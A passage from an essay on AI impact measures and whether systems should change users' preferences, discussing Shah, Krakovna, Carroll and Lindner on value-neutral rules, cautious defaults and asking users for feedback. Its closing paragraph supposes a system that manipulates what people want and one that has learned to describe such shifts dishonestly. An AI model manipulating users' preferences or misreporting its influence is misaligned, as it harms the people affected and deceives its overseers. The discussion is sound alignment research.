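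Shah did not claim to have proved that no measure could satisfy all three demands. Defenders of impact measures replied that researchers had wrongly thought earlier problems in the field were unsolvable. But for preferences, the cases of Bob and Diana come close to a small-scale proof. They have the same mathematical structure, so a value-neutral rule can only forbid influence in both, which is safe but not very useful, or allow it in both.

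One can object that the two descriptions leave out what matters, such as whether the influence relied on falsehoods. Carroll and colleagues respond that including everything relevant would be very hard in practice. Even a designer who managed it would have to decide which facts about an influence make it acceptable, which again requires a value judgment.

Krakovna, who shares Shah's doubts, told Filan (2021) on AXRP that she didn't think neutrality was very important, since a measure can include human preferences. She described the research as "minimalistic value alignment". It is hard to say exactly what people want, but a general rule such as low impact might capture much of what they *don't* want. A system that follows such a rule may not do quite what people hoped, but it could still avoid disasters.

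Applied to preferences, this supports a cautious default while people disagree about which changes are good. Users of a video platform may never agree on whether becoming more religious would be better for them, but they could still agree that the platform shouldn't decide. Too much caution also tends to be easier to correct than manipulation, because people the system left alone can still meet new ideas through friends, while those it manipulated may no longer want to undo the change.

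I don't see a similar case for caution with the gambler, because waiting harms him. The default makes most sense for systems that can do their job without changing anyone, such as a search engine or a video feed, and for people whose preferences aren't already getting worse. A tutor or a therapy chatbot needs an explicit judgment about which changes to pursue, which the natural-change baseline can't provide.

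Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high value of an impact measure could prompt the system to ask people for feedback, leaving the judgment to them, instead of lowering the system's score. A therapy chatbot that predicted a large shift in what a patient wants would describe the shift and ask whether to go on. It would have to ask before the shift, because afterwards it would be asking a person it had already changed. It would also have to describe the shift honestly, which a system with a stake in the answer may have learned not to do.
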